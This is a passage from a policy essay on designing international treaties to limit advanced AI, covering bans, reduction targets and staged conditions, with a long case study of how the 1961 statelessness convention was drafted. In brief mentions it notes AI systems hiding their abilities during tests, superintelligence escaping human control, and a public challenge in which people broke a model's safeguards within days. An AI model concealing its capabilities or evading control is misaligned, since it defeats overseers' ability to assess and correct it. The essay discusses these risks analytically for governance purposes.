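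Such a scale would still have red lines between its grades. Governments would also have to agree that a model had crossed one, probably when its owner had most to gain from continuing. Liu's approach works best if danger grows gradually and people can observe it. If recursive self-improvement made AI systems much more capable within weeks, or if a system hid its abilities during tests, governments might still be discussing the middle grade when they needed to apply the highest.

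### Making society harder to damage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put less effort into restricting AI and more into limiting the harm it can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations adopted them slowly. They expect AI to be adopted slowly too, giving societies time to adapt. They also reject the idea that a highly capable AI system must escape human control. People already control powerful machines through audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-outs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to develop better methods.

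Some supporters of a reduction target object to a ban because of how people misuse technology. A persuasive email written by a model could be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, and the model lacks the information to distinguish the two uses. Email filters and secure logins are a better defense against the theft because they work whether a person or a model wrote the message. For similar reasons, these supporters would defend against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons mainly by strengthening computer security and public health.

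They argue that restrictions on who may build AI could even make matters worse. A ban becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. If governments permitted only a few companies to build advanced systems, thousands of products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws. They prefer measures that would help in many possible futures, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research on risk. They also distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, such as the 10 per cent that Scher and colleagues use.

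A treaty aimed at reduction would lower the risk while leaving most of the hazard in place. States might promise to report incidents and share defences, with few limits on what anyone could build. Such a treaty would work well against harms that people can survive and repair, but would do little against a superintelligence that had taken control.

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground in the magazine Asterisk with Lifland and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. Both groups agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. The case for relying on resilience therefore depends heavily on a forecast of how fast AI will advance, and that forecast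 is less secure if Amodei's account of AI building its own successors is correct.

### A treaty built on managing risk

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a binding treaty adopted in May 2024, already aims at reduction. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The United States, Japan and Israel also took part in the 18 months of negotiations, according to Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*.

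Under Article 16, each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of how severe and how probable the harm is, and must include monitoring throughout a system's life, written records of the risks and, where appropriate, tests before first use. Each party must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on any use of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article requires only this assessment, so a government that considers a ban and decides against it has complied.

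The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use. Governments may either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or take other measures to address the risks. A state could therefore develop a very dangerous system in a military laboratory without breaching the convention, and most of the duties would not affect a company until it made its system available.

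Mahmoud Javadi, a researcher on international relations, explains that the European Union accepted the option for private companies because the United States and its non-European allies wanted it, and the Americans might have left the negotiations without it. Supporters of reduction can call this compromise a success, because the United States and the European Union both signed the convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. But signing does not bind them, and the convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

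Javadi would instead accept fewer members in a future UN treaty in exchange for binding rules that cover companies and national security, and then try to recruit the rest. The best choice depends on whether powerful states would join a strict treaty later, and on how much a weak one achieves in the meantime. Some proposals are even less demanding than the convention's critics would like but focus on the most dangerous systems. A commentary in Il Giornale, an Italian newspaper, recommends that states require developers of powerful AI to have a tested means of stopping it, and someone with the authority to do so, without obliging the leaders to slow down.

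### Goals that people can act on

Supporters of reduction also argue that a reduction target lets people see whether they are making progress. In *When Is a Goal Rational?* (2005), the Swedish philosophers Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson argue that people set a goal to help bring about what it describes, so a goal is rational if having it does help. They propose four criteria for judging this. A goal should be precise about the direction, the amount and the date. It should be evaluable, so that people can find out how close they are to it. It should be approachable, so that people can get nearer to it even if they never reach it. And it should motivate them to act.

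A firm cap can satisfy all four. Suppose the sixty parties to Draft B hold 600 tonnes of Q and agree to cut that to 300 within five years. Once they reach 450 tonnes, they know they are halfway, and a government that has done its share can point to one that hasn't. A ban on something that does not yet exist, such as ASI, offers no such feedback, because a year without ASI could mean either that the treaty is working or that nobody was close to building one.

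Amodei's speed limit is harder to define and verify. Sinha observes that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. None of the company heads who endorsed Amodei's essay in its first weekend named a rate. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still thought "pacing" was a better idea than a pause. A waiting period is more precise because it has a length and a starting date, but inspectors would still have to know what a company was doing with its newest model. The speed limit therefore depends on the evaluators inside the company.

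Governments could set a cruder target. Continuations' blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit the gigawatts of new data centres they build. It argues that self-improvement depends heavily on large additions of computing power, so even a coarse limit would significantly delay it. Large data centres are hard to hide, so it is easy to check whether the target is being met. But the limit would also restrict harmless uses of AI, and developers could partly escape it by finding more efficient training methods.

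The four criteria do not rule out a goal of zero. In 1997, the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Critics called it unrealistic. Edvardsson and Hansson, writing with Helena Rosencrantz in *Vision Zero – Is It Irrational?* (2007), replied that a goal can guide and motivate people even if they never fully reach it. Claes Tingvall, one of the policy's architects, argued that no number of road deaths is morally acceptable. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik objected that money spent on preventing the last few road deaths might save more lives elsewhere.

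Sweden, which had 541 road deaths in 1997, set interim targets on the way to zero. It aimed for at most 270 deaths in 2007 and had 471, then aimed for at most 220 in 2020 and had 204, in a year when the pandemic reduced traffic. A country can therefore pursue an unreachable goal and measure its progress, though these figures don't show how much of the fall came from having zero as the goal.

Sweden's Vision Zero policy aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on the road without banning cars. Engineers lowered speeds and put barriers between lanes so that fewer crashes would kill. Treaty drafters could likewise set a goal of no catastrophes and write duties that reduce the hazard. But road deaths happen separately, so preventing one is a gain even if others still occur. Stopping some ASI projects would not bring the same kind of gain if, as Scher and colleagues believe, one breach could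 be enough for a catastrophe.

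## The case for staged and mixed targets

Treaty drafters can aim to prevent some parts of a hazard and reduce others, and they can change these aims over time. Proposals for AI include bans that lift when conditions are met, limits that turn into bans, bans on the core of the hazard with limits on the rest, and framework treaties that leave the detailed rules until later. People have proposed these largely because governments know too little about future systems to set a permanent target.

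### A ban that lifts on conditions

Most proposals for limiting frontier AI assume that the limits will end one day, but few explain how. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, addresses this question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). He supposes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computation used in training and will raise the cap in steps. He also assumes that they cannot shut down one another's data centres by technical means, so a state that broke the agreement would mainly damage its reputation.

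Finke looked for a model in nine earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, but none of them sets out conditions under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and ends. Their exit clauses deal mainly with states that want to leave early. Some treaties have a fixed term, such as the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which was to run for 15 years with a possible extension of five. Others have no end date but allow withdrawal after extraordinary events. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on that ground in 2002. No state has used the same clause in the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted that his country had violated the convention. A state that finds a treaty too restrictive can stay in and cheat, so making exit harder does not necessarily improve compliance.

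Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. A condition is accurate if states can meet it only when the risk has really fallen, even though companies with money at stake will try to meet it on paper. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether the parties have met it. It preserves sovereignty if a government that changes its mind still has a way out. And it has precedent if similar conditions have worked in other treaties. Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it.

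He then grades seven types of condition:

| Condition for relaxing the ban | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
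| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. In his text, Finke calls the precedent for a ban without conditions low, not medium. He gives a record without incidents a medium grade for accuracy, but doubts that governments could learn much from a quiet period under a ban about what would happen without one. A global project could replace the race between companies, but it would need co-operation that may be unprecedented. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out.

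Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. It covers research on making AI safe as well as society's ability to withstand cyberattacks, unemployment and other shocks. But it is hard to decide when there has been enough progress. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but the council might weigh mass unemployment against extinction differently than they would. Or they could give the council a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. One might be to prove that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs. Finke sketches several such problems but does not recommend any of them as a condition.

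He recommends leaving the choice until later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

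Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast a rival could catch up. He imagines a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, and the fastest builders of any frontier site so far took about four. Members would therefore need to be free of the cap within four months to stay ahead. This calculation suits a cap that only a very large data centre can reach. The MIRI agreement's limit is so much lower that 2,000 H100 chips could reach it in about six days. A short notice period also gives the remaining members less warning of a breakout, and the MIRI agreement requires 12 months' notice.

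The rule for a deadlock may matter more than the length of notice. Finke's agreement appears to lapse if the parties can't agree on either conditions or an extension, so a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposal. The MIRI agreement has no end date, so a deadlock would keep its ban in place, and a government that never wanted ASI could block every proposal to lift it. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide if unanimity looks too unlikely. The parties would have to agree on that group before they knew who would benefit.

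### Gaming the conditions and preparing for the end

Companies would stand to gain a great deal of money from meeting a condition for lifting a ban, and they might find it easier to pass a test than to make AI safe. Finke describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded people for tricking a model with a safeguard into giving harmful answers. In 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If governments had made the first test their condition, they would have relaxed the ban even though the safeguard could be broken in less than a week.

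People who wanted to keep the ban could cheat too. If relaxation depended on a period without AI-related incidents, they could cause some. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, lists 370 incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 to malicious actors, so a few more would be hard to trace to a political motive. A panel of experts would be harder to manipulate than a test score or an incident count. But governments would find it harder to check the panel's reasoning, and they would argue about who should sit on it.

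A ban with a known end date has a different weakness, because companies can prepare for its expiry. If a ban on a product expired on 1 January, manufacturers would build factories and sign up customers the year before, then start full-scale production that day. AI developers could similarly stockpile chips and plan their largest training runs. Finke accepts this objection and says that governments might have to restrict the preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. His plan to raise the cap in steps should help, because developers would gain less from being ready on any one date.

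The Washington Naval Treaty lasted its fixed term of about 14 years, although some parties violated it or its spirit. Japan then used its right to end the treaty for everyone. That is a respectable record for a temporary limit, but it also shows that a state may most want to leave when the term ends.

A fixed cap on computation can become less restrictive over time. Finke expects AI to keep improving under such a cap because developers will find better data and methods. Scher and colleagues estimated that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a developer at the cap could, after five years, build a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. The ban could effectively lapse before the new organisation had proposed its first condition. To avoid this, governments would have to lower the cap regularly or restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

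### A limit that becomes a ban

A treaty can also start by limiting development and require a stop only if there is reason for one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" of this kind. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under close oversight. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each model at intervals during training and could look at its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause.

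Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computation their customers used. The rules would ideally apply to military as well as civilian models, with no exception for an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes set the threshold. The proposals they reviewed put the lowest threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so much of the treaty's effect would still be undecided after countries agreed on its design.

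If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, Finke's treaty keeps it from being built, because it is a ban that lifts on conditions, while this treaty, a limit with a trigger, may let training continue. This treaty could come closer to a ban if the institutes required a safety case, in which the developer has to show that the risk is below a set level. Scholefield and colleagues say that the institutes "may" require one. That choice determines who bears the burden of proof, so it should probably be made in the treaty itself.

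The trigger also depends on tests that are not very good yet. Small changes to the wording of a question can alter a model's results, and testers cannot anticipate every way the model could cause harm. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that if a model cannot answer questions about making a biological weapon, it is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice make the weapon. He suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts do better with the model's help. Such a trial would take time, and developers would want to continue training while it ran.

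Governments would also have to trust one another's testers. For security reasons, an institute may be able to inspect only the models in its own country, so the United States would depend on a Chinese institute to stop a Chinese developer, and vice versa. An institute whose government wanted to win the race would be under pressure to find the risk acceptable. International inspectors could reduce the suspicion, as Scholefield and colleagues suggest, but each state would still be responsible for enforcement. A pause would also apply only to the model that failed, so rivals with similar models could continue until their own institutes reached the same conclusion.

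### A banned core with limits around it

Under a mixed target, states ban the worst part of the hazard at once instead of waiting for a trigger. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early version for AI, drafted while Miotti worked at Conjecture, an AI company. Although the abstract gives the purpose as "to reduce risks", which suggests a reduction target, Article II bans all systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit the MIRI agreement adopted two years later. It also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they need. Developers working between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show they were following safeguards, such as outside audits.

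The draft is staged as well as mixed. A new international agency could lift the 10²⁴ limit if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build and use human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The treaty would not create this agency, but would commit the parties to negotiate about it in good faith. Because the agency would also research powerful AI systems, it would be judging whether its own work was safe enough to end the ban. Miotti also provided for annual reviews of the limits to keep up with better training methods.

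Other drafts have more tiers. In Tolga Bilge's draft, which Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory would let governments study powerful systems without a commercial race, but it would also have an interest in building those systems.

Campaigners have tried to get agreement on the banned core first. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should be off limits everywhere. That deadline is very short compared with the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said on the podcast Global Dispatches that a human-rights report raised the subject at the UN in 2013, and that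 discussions began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

Many participants in those talks want to ban some weapons and restrict the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrict others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants similar rules, including a ban on weapons whose effects are unpredictable. Under this approach, a drone that hunts people by itself would be banned, but an air-defence system that shoots down missiles might stay legal under strict rules.

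This approach led to partial agreement. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to the Red Cross in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

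The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord. Governments did not commit to binding rules, although António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The experts will recommend what legal form the accord should take, so a binding protocol is still possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed only to talk for a 14th year.

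A mixed target evidently did not persuade the main military powers to accept binding limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* explains that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. This made binding limits harder to secure, so the outcome is weak evidence about what a willing majority could achieve elsewhere. It does suggest that states can agree on much of a treaty's content while disagreeing about whether to be bound by it.

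### A framework now and protocols later

The convention on conventional weapons is a framework to which states add protocols, and the autonomous weapons talks are about whether to add another. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who study AI and international law, consider the same structure for AI as a whole. Their paper *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* defines a framework convention as one that starts with loosely specified duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Such a convention usually states an objective, contains broad commitments such as a duty to take "measures", and sets up a regular conference of the parties to negotiate the rest.

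The main attraction of a broad convention is that states can join before they agree on everything. Villalobos and Maas worry that the United States and its allies might otherwise write one treaty about the safety of AI models, while China and developing countries wrote another about sharing the benefits. Both groups could join a broad convention and wait for better evidence before writing detailed rules, which is useful because the technology's dangers are hard to foresee. A hurried treaty might lock in the wrong rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are difficult to amend.

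But the protocols may take many years to follow. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force 11 and 22 years after the climate convention, and two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity took ten and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol on ozone, however, entered into force only four months after its parent convention. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states often choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. Meanwhile, some governments may treat the framework's vague minimum as all they have to do.

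Villalobos and Maas therefore propose a hybrid convention, with detailed rules and inspections from the start wherever states already agree. These rules could, for example, ban highly advanced systems that might be misaligned and could plan far ahead. For everything else, the convention would list the protocols that states had to negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. This would be better than an open-ended promise, but a deadline can only oblige states to negotiate, so they could comply fully and still have no protocol. The hybrid also depends on governments agreeing on some red lines for advanced AI. If they agree only that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", as in the UN resolutions that Villalobos and Maas cite, they share an objective but have not yet agreed on what to prohibit.

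The 1985 ozone convention committed states to research and postponed limits, whereas Finke's agreement would impose limits on AI immediately and postpone the conditions for relaxing them. Delay in setting those conditions would hold back companies that want to train larger models, which gives them a reason to help governments find workable ones. The companies would also have a reason to lobby against the agreement from its first day, and governments would have to accept the limits without knowing what would end them.

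## How the statelessness treaty came to aim at reduction

A stateless person is someone whom no state regards as its national. Many stateless people cannot get identity papers, so they have trouble travelling, working legally or sending their children to school. Statelessness is very different from the harm a dangerous technology can do, because cases happen separately, as road deaths do, and governments cause many of them through their own laws. We can therefore learn little from the treaty's history about inspection or breakout. But it is unusually useful for studying drafting, because governments had two finished drafts to consider, one aimed at preventing statelessness and the other at reducing it.

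### Why the Commission wrote two drafts

Many people became stateless because of a gap between two kinds of nationality law. Some states give their nationality to children born on their soil, and others give it to the children of their nationals. A child born in the second kind of state to parents from the first kind may get neither nationality. Governments also made adults stateless by taking away the nationality of people who had fled, stayed abroad too long or served another country.

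In 1950, the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the International Law Commission to draft one or more conventions to eliminate statelessness. Two years later, the Commission decided to prepare drafts on both eliminating and reducing statelessness, according to its chronology, *Nationality including statelessness*. Roberto Córdova of Mexico wrote the first versions.

In July 1953, the members of the International Law Commission debated whether they needed both a convention to eliminate statelessness and one to reduce it, and the *Summary record of the 211th meeting* (1953) sets out their reasons. Córdova compared the Commission to a doctor with two medicines, a complete cure and a palliative, and wanted to prescribe the cure. Radhabinod Pal of India thought that a commission which tolerated any statelessness would be conniving at the violation of a human right.

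Hersch Lauterpacht, the British member, made the more practical argument that states would take years to ratify even a timid text, so it was prudent to be bold. Britain and other countries that had almost abolished statelessness could, he said, ratify a strict convention as quickly as a weak one, and the rest could then work towards it. The chairman, J. P. A. François of the Netherlands, feared that a single strict text might produce no progress at all. He preferred one convention for states ready to eliminate statelessness and another for those willing to take only modest steps.

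They also disagreed about how much the strict rule would affect descent states. François said that these states would never accept a rule that tied nationality to the place of birth alone. Lauterpacht replied that the rule would apply to perhaps 10 to 20 births a year in the Netherlands. According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 212th meeting* (1953), François answered that the country had 73,000 stateless residents and a birth rate of 23 per thousand. Those figures imply nearly 1,700 births a year, about a hundred times Lauterpacht's estimate, although some of the children would have had a parent with a nationality to pass on.

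The Commission's *Summary record of the 221st meeting* (1953) reports that F. I. Kozhevnikov, the Soviet member, objected to both drafts. He found them very close in substance and said that both placed international law above the sovereignty of states. The softer draft's few extra exceptions could not have met that objection, so it had no advantage with governments that shared it. At the same meeting, Emil Sandström of Sweden remarked that success would depend less on the wording than on how many states joined.

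The Commission kept elimination as a goal when it wrote the reduction draft. By ten votes to two, with one abstention, it adopted a preamble that called for reducing statelessness "so far as its total elimination is not possible". In the debate, recorded in the Commission's *Summary record of the 224th meeting* (1953), Córdova explained that elimination remained the ideal and reduction was one means of reaching it.

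### The two drafts side by side

The Commission sent both drafts to governments in 1953 and received detailed comments from 15 of them. The International Law Commission (1954) then published revised versions in parallel columns. They differ in four of their ten main articles:

| Subject | Draft on eliminating future statelessness | Draft on reducing future statelessness |
|---|---|---|
| **Birth in a party's territory** (article 1) | A child who would otherwise be stateless gets that state's nationality at birth, without conditions. | The child gets the nationality at birth, but the state may make keeping it depend on living there until 18. Anyone who loses it takes a parent's nationality, if the parent's state is a party. That state may also require residence. |
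| **Birth elsewhere** (article 4) | A child who would otherwise be stateless takes the nationality of a parent whose state is a party. | The same, but the parent's state may require the child to live there. |
| **Loss through absence** (article 7) | Nobody may become stateless by leaving, staying abroad or failing to register. | The same for people who are nationals by birth. Naturalised people may lose their new nationality if they go back to live in their country of origin for long enough. |
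| **Deprivation** (article 8) | A state may not take away a person's nationality on any ground if this would leave the person stateless. | A state may do so in two cases: the returning naturalised person, and anyone who voluntarily serves a foreign country after an express prohibition. The person must be able to go to court. |

Suppose a stateless couple have a daughter in a state that is party to the treaty, and the family moves abroad when she is five. She keeps her birth nationality under the elimination draft. The reduction draft lets the state withdraw it when she turns 18, which would leave her stateless because her parents have no nationality to pass on.

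The remaining six articles were the same in both drafts. They covered foundlings, births on ships and aircraft, changes in family status and transfers of territory, and they banned depriving people of nationality for racial, ethnic, religious or political reasons. Both drafts provided for an international tribunal, and the only reservation either allowed was a delay of up to two years while a state changed its laws. The reduction draft was therefore demanding, since nearly every article required states to achieve a particular result.

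The two drafts had become more different since 1953. Some governments wanted to keep the power to take nationality from people who seemed to have lost their attachment to the country, so the Commission added the exception for naturalised people to the reduction draft. It also replaced a rule that only a court could order deprivation with a right of appeal to a court. The elimination draft became stricter. In July 1953 its article on deprivation covered only deprivation as a penalty, but by 1954 it covered any ground. Having a second draft that allowed exceptions may have made it easier for the Commission to keep them out of the elimination draft.

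Even the elimination draft would have left a great deal of statelessness. It applied only to future cases, because the Commission thought it unfeasible to eliminate existing statelessness at once. According to the available statistics, there were about 1.5 million stateless refugees. Lauterpacht also pointed out small gaps, such as the case of a child born on a raft on the high seas.

Governments most often complained that the drafts conflicted with their own laws. The Commission answered that those laws caused statelessness, so a government that wanted to reduce it should expect to amend them.

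### What governments said they wanted

The General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, took up the drafts in October 1954. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice opened for Britain and preferred the elimination draft because its objective was more desirable. But Britain would not change its nationality law for principles that other countries might not apply, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee, 397th Meeting* (1954). Britain wanted a convention likely to win general approval.

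Most delegates who stated a preference over the next few days chose reduction. Pakistan's delegate said that complete elimination did not yet seem possible. Turkey's called the reduction draft wiser and more cautious, and Israel's thought the elimination draft was "already doomed", as the United Nations' *Sixth Committee, 398th Meeting* (1954) records. The Dutch delegate, Bert Röling, argued in the United Nations' *Sixth Committee, 400th Meeting* (1954) that the more rigid a convention was, the fewer states would give up their own rules to join it. Lebanon considered elimination the right goal but preferred the reduction draft, which required less drastic changes at home.

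These statements are predictions by officials who had a stake in them. The French delegate complained that nearly every government that replied had compared the drafts with its existing law and offered to accept whatever already matched. A government might therefore have preferred reduction because it doubted others would join a strict treaty, or because it did not want to change its own law. Röling also warned that the birth rule might make states turn refugees away, for fear of having to accept their children as nationals. Sweden's delegate disagreed, because Britain had such a rule and had given asylum to hundreds of thousands of people.

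Poland rejected both drafts for much the same reason Kozhevnikov did. Its delegate noted that only 15 of the UN's 60 members had commented and took the silence of the other 45 as disapproval. If he was right, the choice between elimination and reduction mattered less than the supporters of either draft believed.

In December 1954 the General Assembly asked for a conference on "the reduction or elimination" of future statelessness, without choosing between the two. The conference was to meet once at least 20 states had agreed to take part, a number Röling had suggested to ensure enough support. It opened more than four years after the Assembly's request.

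### Denmark's alternative

While governments waited, Denmark wrote its own draft. It sent the text and a memorandum to other governments in 1955, and the United Nations reissued them as *Denmark* (1959). Denmark thought many countries would never agree to grant nationality for birth on their soil alone. It argued that European families often moved to another country for a few years, and that a child born there might have no lasting tie to it.

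Under the Danish plan, a child who would otherwise be stateless would normally take a parent's nationality, provided the parent was born in the country of that nationality or had lived there for five years since becoming a national. That country could end the child's nationality after the age of 22 if the child had never lived there. A person born stateless could claim the nationality of their country of birth between the ages of 18 and 23, but only if they had lived there continuously since birth. A child born in Copenhagen to stateless parents would be Danish from birth under either of the Commission's drafts, but would stay stateless for at least 18 years under the Danish plan.

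Denmark admitted that its plan would reduce statelessness by less than the Commission's, but expected to make up for this by attracting far more of the descent states. Yet on deprivation of nationality, the Danish draft adopted the elimination draft's complete ban in substance and left out the Commission's exceptions. Denmark complained that these exceptions suited the laws of certain countries and took no account of similar rules elsewhere. This is a real difficulty with exceptions, since any government can ask why another country's rules were included and its own were not.

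The Danish draft combined a ban on one cause of statelessness with a weaker rule on another. It also shows that a government could accept the strict rule on deprivation and still reject the birth rule in both of the Commission's drafts, so those drafts were not simply a strict and a lenient version of the same thing.

### The conference of 1959 and 1961

Thirty-five states met in Geneva on 24 March 1959. The United Nations' *Final Act* (1961) records that they decided to work from the Commission's reduction draft and also had Denmark's text before them. The elimination draft was no longer considered after that decision and was never opened for signature.

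The British delegate thought the conference risked writing either a convention that few states were prepared to sign or one that many states ratified but that did very little for stateless people. Melanie Khanna and Marcella Rouweler, who both worked on statelessness at UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, think he described the goal of the negotiations well. In their view, the delegates had to balance wide support against a real effect.

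They did not manage it in the time available, and the conference broke up on 18 April with a request to meet again. Hansard's *HC Deb 04 May 1959 vol 605 c30* (1959) records that the MP Barnett Janner called this a breakdown in the House of Commons, but the minister who answered him thought there was probably still a chance of agreement. Deprivation seems to have been the main obstacle, since governments sent in further comments on it before the second session.

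The conference resumed in New York on 15 August 1961 with thirty states taking part, and it adopted the Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness on 28 August. There were 21 votes in favour, according to the news agency JTA's *U.N. Adopts Final Draft of Convention on Reduction of Statelessness*.

The final treaty is weaker than the reduction draft the delegates started from. A state may give its nationality to an otherwise stateless child at birth, or it may wait for an application. If it waits, it can require up to ten years' residence and refuse people who have committed certain serious crimes. This is closer to Denmark's approach than to the Commission's. Disputes go to the International Court of Justice instead of the special tribunal.

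The convention forbids states to make people stateless by depriving them of nationality, but with more exceptions than the Commission proposed. For example, a state may revoke a nationality that someone obtained by fraud. It may also keep the power to revoke nationality for disloyalty, if its law already includes that power and the state declares this when it joins. This condition at least stops governments from adding new grounds later.

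The negotiators chose the softer draft but still argued over exceptions, and the final treaty had more of them than the draft did. If they had started from the elimination draft, they might have bargained down to something like the Commission's reduction draft, or they might have failed to agree on a treaty at all.

### Who joined, and when

The convention was to enter into force two years after its sixth ratification. That ratification came in December 1973, so the convention took effect in December 1975, more than 14 years after its adoption. On its fiftieth anniversary in 2011 it had 38 parties, fewer than one for each year of its existence, as the Open Society Justice Initiative pointed out in *Why the Convention on Statelessness Matters*. Khanna and Rouweler write that halfway through its existence so far, the treaty would have seemed "virtually dead in the water". They attribute this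 to its being too far-reaching and controversial for most states. Negotiators had already weakened the text several times to attract those states.

The governments that had asked for a softer treaty were slow to join it. The Netherlands ratified in 1985, and Pakistan, Turkey, Israel and Lebanon, which had also preferred the reduction draft in 1954, were still outside the convention in 2022. Britain, which had preferred elimination, ratified in 1966. Five countries are a small sample, and governments change their minds over 60 years, but a delegate's preference for the weaker draft was evidently a poor guide to whether the country would join.

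Lauterpacht was right that states would take years to ratify even a modest text. He also claimed that a more ambitious one would have taken no longer, which is untested. Britain's record counts somewhat against it. When Britain ratified, it used the clause on disloyalty to keep a power to make naturalised citizens stateless, which the elimination draft would have forbidden. In 2014 Parliament relied on that clause to let ministers take citizenship from some naturalised people who had no other nationality, if there were reasonable grounds to believe they could get one. So Britain, one of the elimination draft's strongest supporters, might have refused to ratify it, or might have ratified it and lacked that power in 2014.

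Fewer than a fifth of the parties have made a declaration to keep such powers, which would be at most 15 of the 78 parties the convention had by about 2022. The rest are bound much as they would have been under the elimination draft, and may take nationality from disloyal citizens only if those citizens have another one. One could conclude that the clause weakened the treaty little and brought in a few states that would otherwise have stayed out, or that most parties never needed it. The number of declarations is consistent with both readings, because it doesn't reveal which of the declaring states would have joined without the clause.

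It is just as hard to say how much statelessness the convention has prevented. UN officials said in 1961 that they could not estimate how many people it might affect. In 2011 the Open Society Justice Initiative put the world's stateless population at more than 12 million, but that figure includes people in countries that never joined, such as Myanmar, whose 1982 citizenship law left most Rohingya without a nationality.

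### A treaty that asked for less

A third text, the convention on the status of stateless persons, offers a partial comparison. Another UN conference adopted it in September 1954, a few days before the Sixth Committee's debate. It improves how states treat stateless people but does not end their statelessness. In many matters a party need only treat them as well as it treats foreigners in general. Fitzmaurice told the committee that this was doubtless the most that states would concede at the time.

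The status convention got its first six ratifications in about five and a half years, compared with 12 years for the 1961 convention, and had 96 parties by 2022. This supports Röling's view that states join more readily when a treaty requires less of them. The evidence is not strong, because governments had already accepted a similar and more generous treaty for refugees in 1951 and knew what they were signing. The status convention's lead in membership is also modest for a text that does not require a state to give anyone a nationality at birth, so that a government could comply fully while making more people stateless every year.

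### The return of zero

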